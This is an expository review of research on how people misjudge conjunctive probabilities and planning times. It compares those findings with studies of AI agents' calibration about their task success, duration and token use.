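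Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested whether people would do better if they knew the parts of a chain from experience. On a screen, 29 students at the University of Basel each saw five boxes of solid and striped marbles in unknown proportions and watched 40 marbles come out of each box. They then estimated the chance of drawing a given kind of marble from one box, and the chance of drawing given kinds from two boxes at once. The students then repeated the procedure with another 40 marbles per box. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus.

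The second round raised the correlation between the students' estimates for single boxes and the true odds from 0.62 to 0.79. The students also got better at ranking the pairs, where the correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But they overestimated the pairs' odds by an average of 18 points in the first round and 17 in the second, and they committed the conjunction fallacy about half the time in both.

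Nilsson and colleagues think people average the odds instead of multiplying them, and give more weight to the less likely event. Their version of the rule is

estimated joint odds = 0.8 × lower odds + 0.2 × higher odds

For one box with a 50% chance and another with an 80% chance, this weighted average gives 56%, while the true joint odds are 40%. The estimate can never fall below the lower of the two odds, so the rule produces a conjunction fallacy whenever the odds differ. It also ranks pairs fairly well, because pairs with a very unlikely part get low estimates. That would explain why the students' rankings improved with experience while their overestimation stayed the same, since averaging gives too high an estimate even when a person knows the exact odds of each part.

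The second experiment had 41 students, four boxes and three rounds, with 100 marbles from each box in every round. For half the students, the screen showed their earlier estimate for each box while they judged the pairs. The others had to remember those estimates. With the reminder, students overestimated the pairs by 8 points on average across the rounds, compared with 20 without it. Their rankings were also better, with a correlation of 0.71 compared with 0.38.

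The aid helped some people far more than others. In the last round, 8 of the 20 students who had it committed the conjunction fallacy on fewer than 10% of the pairs, and 6 committed it on more than 90%. Nilsson and colleagues concluded that students who knew how to multiply the odds could now do so reliably. Students who averaged the odds did so more consistently, and committed the fallacy more often than similar students without the aid. Seeing the odds of each part, which is the starting point for the correction method called unpacking, helps only if people combine them correctly.

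With about 20 students in each group, the aided group could have been somewhat better at the task from the start, which may explain some of the improvement. In the first round, before judging any pairs, its estimates for single boxes were typically off by 9 points, compared with 16 for the other group.

### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued in the 1990s that the Linda problem doesn't show an error in probability. On the frequentist view, a probability is the share of cases in which something happens over a long series. Linda is one person, so the theory doesn't apply to her and an answer about her can't violate it. Gigerenzer also stressed that the fallacy becomes much rarer when people are asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

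Kahneman and Tversky replied that they had themselves reported the benefit of such questions, and that the fallacy can also occur in judgments of frequency. They had asked some people how many seven-letter words in a few pages of a novel end in "ing", and others how many have "n" as the second-to-last letter. The first group gave higher numbers, although every word that ends in "ing" also has "n" in that position. They added that people have to judge single events all the time, whether or not statisticians approve.

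The objection is weaker against the experiments with marbles and spinners, because those draws and spins can be repeated indefinitely. Nilsson and colleagues defined probability for their students as the share of draws in an infinite series, and the students still overestimated. People also overestimated when Fischhoff asked for a count. He asked how many of the 12 sets would end with all three pointers on black, and each group's average answer was between 3.1 and 3.6, when the right answer was about 0.6.

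Tversky and Kahneman noted that people could test their calibration by keeping a tally of their forecasts for single events, even if no individual forecast can be proved wrong.

### Anchoring, averaging or noise

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, defend people's grasp of probability. In their account, people estimate the odds of an event by counting remembered cases, as probability theory says they should, but now and then misread a case. If d is the chance of misreading a case and P is the true probability, then

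average estimate = P(1 − d) + (1 − P)d = P + d(1 − 2P)

The first term in the middle covers cases where the event happened and the person remembers it correctly, and the second covers cases where it didn't happen but the person counts it anyway. When P is small, there are many more chances to count an event that didn't happen than to miss one that did, so the average estimate is too high. When P is above 50%, the average estimate is too low. Random mistakes therefore pull estimates towards 50%.

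Anchoring, averaging and noise make very different predictions for long chains. Each step in the table has a 95% chance of success. Tversky and Kahneman never said how far people adjust, so the anchoring column assumes they adjust halfway from the odds of a single step to the true odds of the whole chain. The noise column assumes people misread 10% of cases.

| Steps | True joint odds | Anchoring | Averaging | Noise |
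|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 86% |
| 5 | 77% | 86% | 95% | 72% |
| 20 | 36% | 65% | 95% | 39% |
| 50 | 8% | 51% | 95% | 16% |

If people average, adding steps of equal difficulty doesn't lower their estimate, so the error grows until it is nearly as large as the odds of completing a single step. If they anchor, their estimate falls too slowly and, with this amount of adjustment, levels off just below 48%. Noise makes people underestimate short chains and overestimate long ones by at most d, which is 10 points here.

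Bar-Hillel's bets are hard to explain by noise. If people misread cases less than half the time, their average estimate lies between the true probability and 50%. The average for seven reds in a row would therefore stay below 50%, and most people should have preferred the single draw.

Noise also seems too weak to explain the spinner results. People's estimates averaged 68% and 80% for single spinners that were 71% and 84% black, which fits a misreading rate of about 6%. At that rate, their average estimate for three 50% spinners all landing on black would be 17%, but it was 34%. Although Costello and Watts built their model for events that people recall, and the spinners were in plain view, they intended their argument to cover noise from any source.

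Nilsson and colleagues tested an earlier version of the noise account. If random variation caused the conjunction fallacy, people with the most erratic answers should commit it most often. The first experiment found almost no relation between how erratic people's answers were and how often they committed the fallacy. In the second experiment, among students who had the memory aid, those who committed the fallacy more than 90% of the time were the most consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between their estimates in the last two rounds.

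The best evidence for Costello and Watts comes from combining several estimates. Probability theory requires that

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In their model, noise biases each of the four estimates, but the biases cancel in the sum. In people's answers, the sum did average close to zero, even though the separate estimates were biased. Costello and Watts argue that there would be no reason for biases from rules of thumb to cancel so closely. But a rule based on averaging can also make them cancel. Suppose people use 0.8 × lower + 0.2 × higher for "A and B", and swap the weights for "A or B". The two estimates then add up to exactly P(A) + P(B), so the sum is zero.

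Anchoring and averaging are harder to tell apart. If people started at the odds of a single step and adjusted halfway to the correct answer, they would give 31%, 13% and 6% for the three sets of equal spinners in Fischhoff's study, close to the average estimates across everyone of 34%, 13% and 8%. But few people may have reasoned that way. Those who mostly broke the rule gave estimates close to the odds of a single spinner, as averaging predicts, and those who mostly obeyed it came much closer to multiplying. Combining the two groups produces averages that look like anchoring. Nilsson and colleagues saw a similar split. Multiplying described about half of the students with the memory aid at least as well as averaging did, but only 3 of the 21 students without it.

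Most of these experiments used only two or three events, so they provide little evidence about chains of twenty. *The Conjunction Effect* found that people rated conjunctions of three statements as less likely than conjunctions of two. If people simply averaged the likelihoods of the statements, their ratings would stay the same when the third statement was as likely as the others and fall when it was less likely.

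Anchoring may still describe the people who obeyed the rule. Fischhoff gave them sets of spinners with different individual odds but the same true joint odds of 12.5%. On average, they estimated 20% for three 50% spinners, but only 11% for spinners at 25%, 59% and 84%. Perhaps people start from the weakest step and adjust downwards, so a chain looks safest when it has no obvious weak step. The pattern didn't appear when people saw percentages instead of spinners, or in the landfill version, so it may not be general. If it is, people should make some of their worst overestimates on chains of many equally reliable steps.

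## Do agents misjudge chains of events in the same way?

The people in Fischhoff's spinner experiment rated each part accurately but combined the parts incorrectly. An agent that estimates an 80% chance of completing a task when the true chance is 35% may have made the same mistake, or it may have overrated every step and then multiplied correctly. Help with the arithmetic would address the first mistake, but an agent that overrates its steps needs better information about its own reliability.

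### Two sources of error

Three figures are enough to tell these mistakes apart: the agent's stated odds for the whole task, the product of its stated odds for the individual steps, and the true odds that every step succeeds.

ln(stated joint / true joint) = ln(stated joint / product of stated step odds) + ln(product of stated step odds / true joint)

The equation holds for any set of figures because the product cancels out on the right. The logarithms turn multiplied ratios into added terms. The first term on the right is the combining error, the error people make with spinners. It is zero if the agent's figure for the whole task equals the product of its figures for the steps. The second term is the step-rating error, which is positive if the agent overrates the steps.

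Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a true success rate of 90%. The agent rates each step at 95% and the whole task at 80%. The true chance of completing all ten steps is 35%, and the product of the agent's step ratings is 60%. On a log scale, the error from combining the steps is ln(0.80/0.60) = 0.29 and the error from rating them is ln(0.60/0.35) = 0.54, for a total of 0.83. About a third of the overestimate therefore comes from combining the steps and two thirds from rating them.

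The step-rating error grows with the length of the task because each step adds 0.054 to it. Few people would notice an overestimate of five points on a single step, but over 20 steps it turns a 12% chance into 36%, even if the agent multiplies the probabilities correctly. A step that the agent forgets to list also adds to this error, because it counts as certain to succeed.

Fischhoff's participants gave a half-black spinner about a 49% chance of landing on black. Multiplying their ratings for three spinners gives about 12%, but on average they put the chance of all three landing on black at 34%. Their combining error was 1.06 and their step-rating error was −0.06. Agents probably don't share this pattern, because they are overconfident even on single-step tasks, but they could also make the combining error.

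### Two-part questions

Matta and colleagues looked for a combining error in questions that take two facts to answer, such as "Where was the director of this film born?" They measured a model's confidence in its answer to the full question, in the correct answer to the first part (who directed the film), and in its answer to the second part when given the correct first answer. They then compared the first figure with the product of the other two.

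Their main model was Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, which answered each question 16 times. The researchers measured its confidence in several ways, including the probability it stated that its answer was right (spoken confidence) and the share of the 16 answers that agreed (repeated sampling). Confidence in the whole question differed from the product by an average of 0.060 for spoken confidence and 0.257 for repeated sampling. The model was also more confident in the whole question than in its easier second part on 4.9% of questions under spoken confidence and 31% under repeated sampling.

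Spoken confidence looks far more coherent, but only because the model gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. If it gives 100% to both parts and to the whole, the figures satisfy the product rule, since 1 = 1 × 1, but they can still be far from the truth. On a separate set of factual questions, spoken confidence had a calibration error of 0.778, compared with 0.251 for repeated sampling. Both were measured with a version of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy.

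When ratings are near 100%, this test therefore attributes the error to the ratings of the parts. Suppose a model gives each of two parts 99% and the whole question 98%, when its true chance of answering the whole question is 50%. The combining error is zero and the step-rating error is 0.67. A model can therefore pass this test by giving every question a high rating, without multiplying the ratings of the parts.

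Longer chains are a harder test. If an agent rated each of fifty steps at 99%, the product would be 61%, so giving the whole task 98% would be a combining error of 0.48. This matters for models like Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts before coding tasks averaged 99%. For that forecast to be coherent on a ten-step task, the model would have to rate a typical step at about 99.9%.

The larger deviation under repeated sampling is harder to interpret because it is an absolute difference, which doesn't show whether confidence in the whole was above or below the product. The paper's appendix doesn't give the direction either. On the 31% of questions where confidence in the whole exceeded confidence in a part, it was also above the product, as in the conjunction fallacy, because a product of two probabilities can't exceed either of them. On the other 69%, it could have been above or below.

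Some of the 31% may not be mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly believes that a famous director made the film, and knows where that director was born. It will be confident in its answer to the full question. When it learns that the real director is obscure, its confidence in the birthplace rightly drops. The second part is easier only if the model already had the first part right. The same problem can inflate the average deviation, because confidence in the whole may rest on a wrong first answer, while the product always uses the correct one.

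Larger models did no better in a smaller follow-up. Llama-3.3-70B deviated from the product by 0.286, and Llama-3-8B by 0.244. Across five models, the share of questions on which the whole got a higher probability than the easier part ranged from 14% to 40%. Judging by the margins of error, though, each of these rates is based on only about 14 to 40 questions.

Reasoning helped Llama-3-8B, one of the weaker models. When Matta and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, its average deviation fell from 0.244 to 0.144. Its calibration error on single questions fell less, from 0.271 to 0.212. If the drop in deviation means the model combined its ratings better, reasoning improved the combining more than the ratings themselves. But reasoning doesn't guarantee coherence, since the main model also reasons before it answers and still deviated by 0.257.

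Reasoning also did almost nothing to make Llama's confidence more consistent across wordings. Its confidence still differed by about 0.49 on average between two versions of the same question. Differences that large would cause sizeable deviations from the product rule even in a model that didn't tend to overrate conjunctions.

### Newer models and the law of total probability

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) separates this kind of noise from lasting inconsistency. It tests whether seven current models follow the law of total probability, under which the chance of an event is the average of its chances under each possible condition, weighted by how likely each condition is.

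In one item, newspapers disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Based on the track records, one paper has a 25.8% chance of being a careful source. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that paper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash used a separate prompt for each of these figures, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit the others.

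Other items used claims that are true only if all their parts are true. When the condition is one of those parts, the claim can't be true without it, so the law reduces to the product rule. In one example, a part had a 48.7% chance of being true, and the whole claim had a 93.9% chance if that part was true, giving it an overall chance of about 46%.

Across all the items of both kinds, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from their own calculations by less than two percentage points on average. The other models were less consistent, and they erred in different directions on the claims with several parts:

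- Claude Haiku 5.5 rated the whole too high, by roughly five points for a claim near 50%, when the prompt stated all the probabilities.
- DeepSeek V4-Pro also rated it too high by about five points, but when the prompt described the probabilities in words such as "usually".
- Gemini 3.8 Flash rated it too low by about eight points when the prompt used words.

The students in the study by Nilsson and colleagues overestimated the probability of pairs of draws by 17 or 18 points. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but these average errors are all much smaller, and one of them is an underestimate.

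Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's errors mostly scattered around zero when the wording changed, while many of Gemini's persisted. In the models with clear persistent errors, only a small part of the error was shared by all items, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer wouldn't remove the errors. They also don't look like the result of a habit such as averaging the odds of the parts, which would push estimates for nearly every conjunction upwards.

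More reasoning didn't make the models more coherent. The two most coherent models used about 400 and 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while third-place DeepSeek used about 16,900. When different wordings of the same question led a model to reason for longer, its answers were no more consistent. Some reasoning may help a weak model such as Llama-3-8B, but the models compared here all reasoned already.

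Older models resembled people more closely. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about pairs of future events, such as a random day in England being cold or rainy. They combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, including

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

This sum was positive for both people's and the models' answers. Sums with as many positive terms as negative ones stayed near zero for both. The larger model in each family produced sums closer to zero overall.

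Zhu and Griffiths favoured an explanation in which a judge draws N samples from its underlying belief and mixes them with a prior centred on 50%. If P is the belief and β is the strength of the prior, then

average estimate = (N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

Like Costello and Watts's noise model, this pulls every estimate towards 50% but never past it. With N at 10 and β at 1, a belief of 8% becomes 15% and a belief of 36% becomes 38%. It therefore can't explain why GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of its coding tasks, estimated its chance of success beforehand at 70% on average. The underlying beliefs must have been too high as well.

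The strongest current models therefore probably err more in estimating the odds of each step than in combining those odds. They can combine probabilities almost correctly, and agents overestimate their odds even on single-step tasks. But Potash tested claims about the world, with all the evidence in the prompt. A model that combines those probabilities correctly may still estimate its odds on a coding task without first breaking the task into steps. Potash also didn't test chains of ten or twenty parts, where a small bias in combining probabilities could grow.

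### Comparisons with people

Several studies have asked people and models the same or similar questions. Each question stands alone, so the studies measure how people and models rate single steps but not how they combine them. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) used five tasks, including predicting football results, identifying sketches and answering trivia. In the sketch and trivia tasks, participants predicted their own scores after a short practice round and estimated them again at the end.

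| Task | Participant | Correct | Forecast before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| 20 sketches | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| 20 sketches | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| 22 trivia questions | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| 22 trivia questions | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |

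Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in twenty, then raised its estimate of its own score from 10 to more than 14. With experience, people estimated their sketch scores more accurately, while both models did so less accurately. On trivia, by contrast, people lost confidence without becoming more accurate, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score both times, but by less the second time.

Across the five tasks, the models' estimates of their total scores were more accurate than people's in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally accurate in four and less accurate in seven. The models date from 2023 to early 2025. Cash and colleagues warn that people and models may reach similar figures by different processes.

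People and models seemed to differ in how finely they grade their confidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people thought they had answered 70% of questions correctly, just four points too high, while models of similar accuracy were much more overconfident. People's overconfidence disappeared as they became less certain. Those who were completely sure were right 81% of the time, and those who put their chances at 50% were right 54% of the time.

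Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that models' confidence varied less with difficulty than people's did. They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on science questions at high-school, college and expert level. The human figures came from an earlier experiment with different questions, so the comparison is loose. But on two sets of 100 open-ended questions, GPT-4o was more confident on the harder set. It answered 74% of the easier set correctly with an average confidence of 77%, and 31% of the harder set correctly with an average confidence of 87%.

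GPT-4o's confidence depended heavily on how the researchers asked. When they showed it ten questions at a time and asked how many it could answer, without having it answer them, its average confidence was 75% on the easier set and 25% on the harder one. It got 36% of the harder set right, so it had become underconfident there. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it. That can't be the main cause of agents' overconfidence on coding tasks, because Barkan and colleagues also asked for forecasts without a solution, and these were still too high.

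### Sensitivity to difficulty

Harder questions usually differ from easier ones in other ways too, such as topic or wording. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) avoided this by changing a single number. They gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked for a guess at the person's age at death and the odds that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They took the true odds for each guess from official life tables.

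With a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, and the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average estimate was 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The true odds rose by 82 points, but the estimates rose by only 46.

The prompt asked every model to reason step by step, but most of this insensitivity came from the six chat models rather than the five marketed by their developers as reasoning models. For every ten points of added difficulty, the chat models' overconfidence grew by an average of 7.3 points, and the reasoning models' by only 1.7. Claude Haiku 3's overconfidence grew by almost ten points, so its stated odds hardly moved. The correlation between stated and true odds was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. So the finding that models' confidence barely moves with difficulty fits older chat models best, at least when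 the prompt makes the difficulty plain, which a coding task doesn't do because it doesn't state a margin of error.

People are also overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, but this similarity is weak evidence of a shared cause. Michael and colleagues explain that any forecaster whose confidence follows its accuracy imperfectly will show this pattern. When accuracy drops by 40 points and confidence by only 20, overconfidence rises by 20 points, regardless of why confidence fell less.

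An agent that always reports the same confidence can also appear to make the human error with chains. In the same ten-step task as before, with true step odds of 0.90, an agent that gives 80% to each step and to the whole task still has a total error of 0.83. But the product of its step ratings is 11%, so its combining error is 2.01 and its step-rating error is −1.18. These figures look like an extreme case of the human mistake, although the agent never combined its step ratings.

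### An experiment to separate the errors

To measure both terms, researchers would have to vary the number of steps while keeping the difficulty of each step fixed, and ask for the odds of completing each step as well as the whole task. A search found no such study. Several studies come close, and most of them supply the true odds.

- *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested models on chains of different lengths, with 40 trials at each length, and fitted a single success rate per step. For Claude on one kind of task, that rate was 0.863, which implies even odds at about 4.7 steps. Its measured accuracy crossed 50% at about that length.
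- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) had models repeat one operation, inserting an item into a data structure, so that only the number of repetitions changed. Accuracy dropped much more sharply on the chains than on single insertions.
- *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) followed agents through command-line tasks with up to six segments. Of the runs that reached a segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to success rates of 47% and 16%.
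- *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) comes nearest to including forecasts. Models filled gaps in proofs, where a larger gap needs more steps, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Accuracy dropped sharply as the gaps grew. But a rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so nobody can multiply it across steps.

The experiment could use chains like these, with 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. In separate conversations, researchers would ask an agent for its odds of completing the whole chain and its odds of completing a particular step if all the earlier ones had succeeded. They would then have the agent attempt each chain a few hundred times.

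The true odds of passing each step have to come from those full runs, as the share of runs reaching the step that pass it, because testing each step alone would give the wrong figure. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) combined tasks that models had solved three times out of three. Accuracy fell on every set of tasks except two that needed little reasoning, and running out of room in the prompt explained almost none of the drop. Some of the drop was bound to happen, because a model that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it three times in a row about half the time. But Zhao's arithmetic chains also became harder when they were part of a longer task.

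The table shows what three agents would forecast if they rated every step at 0.95 when its true odds were 0.90. One agent multiplies its ratings, one adjusts halfway from its rating for a single step towards the product, and one averages its ratings.

| Steps | True joint odds | Multiplies | Adjusts halfway | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 86% | 95% |
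| 10 | 35% | 60% | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 65% | 95% |

All three agents have the same step-rating error, which reaches 1.08 at 20 steps. The agent that multiplies has no combining error at any length. The agent that averages has a combining error of 0.97 at 20 steps, so its two errors are almost equal.

An agent that gives 95% to everything would also produce the last column. To distinguish it from an agent that averages, researchers would need a second set of chains that vary in difficulty but not in length. An agent that averages will lower its forecast for the whole chain when it rates the steps lower, while one that always gives 95% won't lower either. The steps within a chain should also look different, even though they are equally hard, because a model given twenty identical steps may recognise a textbook problem and multiply the probabilities, which it might never do for a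 real project.

Rounding could spoil the measurement. In the life-expectancy test, 91% of the odds stated by chat models and 61% of those stated by reasoning models were multiples of five. An agent that believes each of 20 steps has a 97% chance of success should give the whole chain a 54% chance. If it rounds its step ratings to 95%, their product is only 36%, and its accurate answer of 54% looks like a combining error of 0.42. Asking the agent how many times in 1,000 a step would fail should reduce the problem.

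## Do agents also underestimate how long a task will take?

Agents usually overestimate how long a task will take them. People are too hopeful about their own projects, predicting that they will go faster or better than similar past projects did, even though they know how those went. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this mistake the planning fallacy in 1979. If agents overrated their odds of success for the same reason, they should underestimate their working time too.

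### The planning fallacy in people

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross phoned 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses. They asked each student for a best guess of the submission date, and for the dates if everything went as well or as badly as possible. The 33 students who submitted within two semesters took 55.5 days on average.

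| Forecast | Average prediction | Students who submitted by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

Fewer than half the students met even their worst-case date. Their best guesses were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to submit later, with a correlation of 0.77.

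In two further studies, Buehler and colleagues asked students when they would finish tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, and how sure they were of finishing by then. One group was 74% sure about its schoolwork and finished 37% of it on time; for its other tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%. Another group was 84% sure about its schoolwork and finished 44% on time. Overconfidence ranged from 27 to 40 percentage points, not far from what Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents. Students who knew that the researchers would check their accuracy were equally optimistic, so they weren't just trying to look good.

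Students in the last group also thought aloud while predicting. Of their thoughts, 71% were plans for getting the work done, only 3% were about possible problems, and 7% were about past experience, mostly successes. Psychologists call this kind of forecasting the inside view, which means predicting from the details of the case at hand. The outside view means predicting from the results of similar past cases.

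The students knew their past results, since they reported in a classroom survey that they had finished 68% of their projects later than expected. But they gave more temporary and specific reasons for their own delays than for their friends'. For instance, an academic who blames visiting in-laws for a wasted weekend can still expect to get everything done the next weekend.

Recalling when they had finished similar work didn't by itself correct people's forecasts. Buehler and colleagues gave students a computer assignment that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks. Some students first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline, but their forecasts were still a day too early on average. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. Their forecasts were still off by about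 two days, but they were too late as often as too early.

People are less optimistic about how quickly other people will finish a project. Buehler and colleagues had 123 observers each read about one of the students with the computer assignment, including that student's forecast. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. About half the observers mentioned the student's past work, compared with 2% of the students, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But knowing about past work explains only part of the difference, because observers who saw the student's plans and nothing about past work still predicted 8.0 days.

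### Forecasts in minutes

Agents tend to err in the same direction as those observers. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take them. The tasks ranged from exam questions to software engineering, document editing and AI research. In separate sessions, the same agents did the tasks with no time limit.

| Agent | Median forecast | Median runtime | Forecasts that were too high | Average factor | Typical miss |
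|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The average factor is the geometric mean of the forecast divided by the runtime, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out, whereas the typical miss ignores direction. An agent that forecasts double the actual time on one task and half of it on another has an average factor of 1 and a typical miss of 2. Astra and Fable were only mildly biased, but their forecasts were typically off by a factor of almost three. Some of this error is due to chance, because each agent did each task only once and its runtime would differ on another attempt.

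The agents could tell long tasks from short ones. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's and Fable's forecasts were about eight times as long, and Astra's were about 13 times as long.

Earlier models barely made this distinction. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 score their own work on program-rebuilding tasks, and the models also forecast how long they would take. Both gave similar forecasts for almost every program, often around an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Opus looked well calibrated only because its usual runtime happened to be close to its usual guess.

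The errors are larger on very short tasks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) tested models on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds, such as writing a function or summarising a document. GPT-5's average forecast was seven times the actual duration, and GPT-4o's was more than four times. But two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated more often than they overestimated. Their median forecasts were 0.55 and 0.78 times the actual duration, and their forecasts were not significantly related to how long each task took.

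Garikaparthi also gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o six tool-using tasks, such as debugging a project with several files. GPT-5 completed all six in 41 to 75 seconds each, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too long. GPT-4o completed two tasks in 8 and 12 seconds, after predicting that each would take more than ten times as long. It failed the other four after about ten minutes each, and had underestimated how long three of them would take.

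Models may also misjudge which of two tasks will take them longer, even when they don't have to estimate a time. Garikaparthi tested this with 11 pairs in which the task that sounded harder was actually quicker. For example, a programming task rated "hard" took 9.4 seconds, while a logic puzzle rated "medium" took 10.1. GPT-5 chose correctly on only 2 pairs (18%). Someone guessing at random would do that badly about 3% of the time, so Garikaparthi concluded that GPT-5 was judging by how difficult the tasks seemed.

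This is weak evidence, though. Four models took the test, and if all four had guessed at random, the chance of at least one scoring that low would have been about 12%. GPT-4o got 6 of the 11 pairs right. Four pairs also differed by less than a second, which is too small a gap for any forecaster to predict reliably.

### Forecasts in tokens

Agents make the opposite error when they forecast tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models estimate their token use on 500 coding tasks before starting, and the models could explore the project first. All eight tended to underestimate both how many tokens they would read and how many they would write. The correlation between forecast and actual use was at most 0.39.

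The number of tokens read is especially hard to guess because the agent sends the model the whole conversation again at every round. A file that the agent opens early therefore counts dozens of times. Token use also varies by chance. Across repeated attempts at the same task, a model's highest token count was on average about twice its lowest.

An agent with a limited budget also needs to notice when the budget is about to run out. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting five models work without a limit, then replaying the record of each attempt one turn at a time. At every turn, the same model was given the limit and the amount it had used so far. It then either estimated a range for how much more it would need or said it could no longer finish within the limit. The tasks were box-pushing puzzles, questions that needed several searches, coding tasks, and running a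 simulated warehouse with limits on money, weeks and storage space.

In all 20 combinations of model and task type, when the models' estimated ranges missed the true figure, they were more often too low than too high. Weaker models were more optimistic. In attempts that eventually failed, the models had used 60% of the budget and still said they could finish in more than 70% of cases. This share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the attempt. On the search questions, three of the five models never correctly predicted a failure, but their attempts lasted only two to four turns on average, which gave them few chances to do so.

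Even so, Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each attempt at the model's first warning would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failures, while lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Although most warnings come late, the savings can be this large because a single early warning ends an attempt, even if the model would have gone back to predicting that it could finish.

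The token studies used different models from the 222-task study, which could explain some of the contrast between minutes and tokens. The timing of the question doesn't explain it, because Bai and colleagues also asked before the work began.

Agents could make both errors at once. Suppose an agent will write 100,000 tokens in 20 minutes, but forecasts 50,000 tokens and 60 minutes. Its forecasts imply that it writes about 830 tokens a minute, but it actually writes 5,000. It has underestimated the amount of work by half and its speed by a factor of six.

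### Human working times

An agent may misjudge its speed because its training text describes how long tasks take people. Garikaparthi argues that models learn these human durations but can't observe how fast they generate text. That speed depends on the hardware, the network and the provider's settings, none of which appear in the prompt.

Experiments that changed how much a model reasoned support this explanation. When Garikaparthi raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high, its median overestimate fell from 7.8 to 3.8 times the actual duration. The forecasts improved mainly because the model worked longer, which brought its actual durations closer to human ones. Qwen3-8B already underestimated its time, and letting it reason made the underestimate worse. Neither model's forecasts seemed to account for the extra time its reasoning would take.

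Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found, however, that models predict longer times for people than for themselves, so they aren't simply repeating human working times. Claude Fable 5's forecasts for a skilled human professional were about four times as long as its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person, which is about two years of full-time work. Replacing "complete" with "finish" in the question changed the forecasts by only about 10%, so the difference between the agent and the person was not just an effect of wording.

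The models may start from a human time and shorten it too little, as people do when they anchor on a number. Fable 5 and Sol predicted they would be no faster than a person on short tasks and about ten times faster on long ones. Their forecasts were also too long by a larger factor on short tasks than on long ones. Anchoring would produce this pattern if agents are much faster than people even on short tasks. Nobody has shown that the models produce their forecasts this way, though, and they could reach similar figures from a rough sense of their own typical runtimes.

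Human working times would also be an unreliable guide to how much work a task will take an agent. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use on coding tasks with experts' estimates of how long a person would need for the same tasks, and found a rank correlation of only 0.32. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Even if an agent knew exactly how many times faster than a person it usually was, it would still often be wrong about a particular task.

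General caution is a less likely explanation. A forecaster that allowed extra minutes out of caution would also allow extra tokens and lower its estimate of its odds of success, but agents usually do neither.

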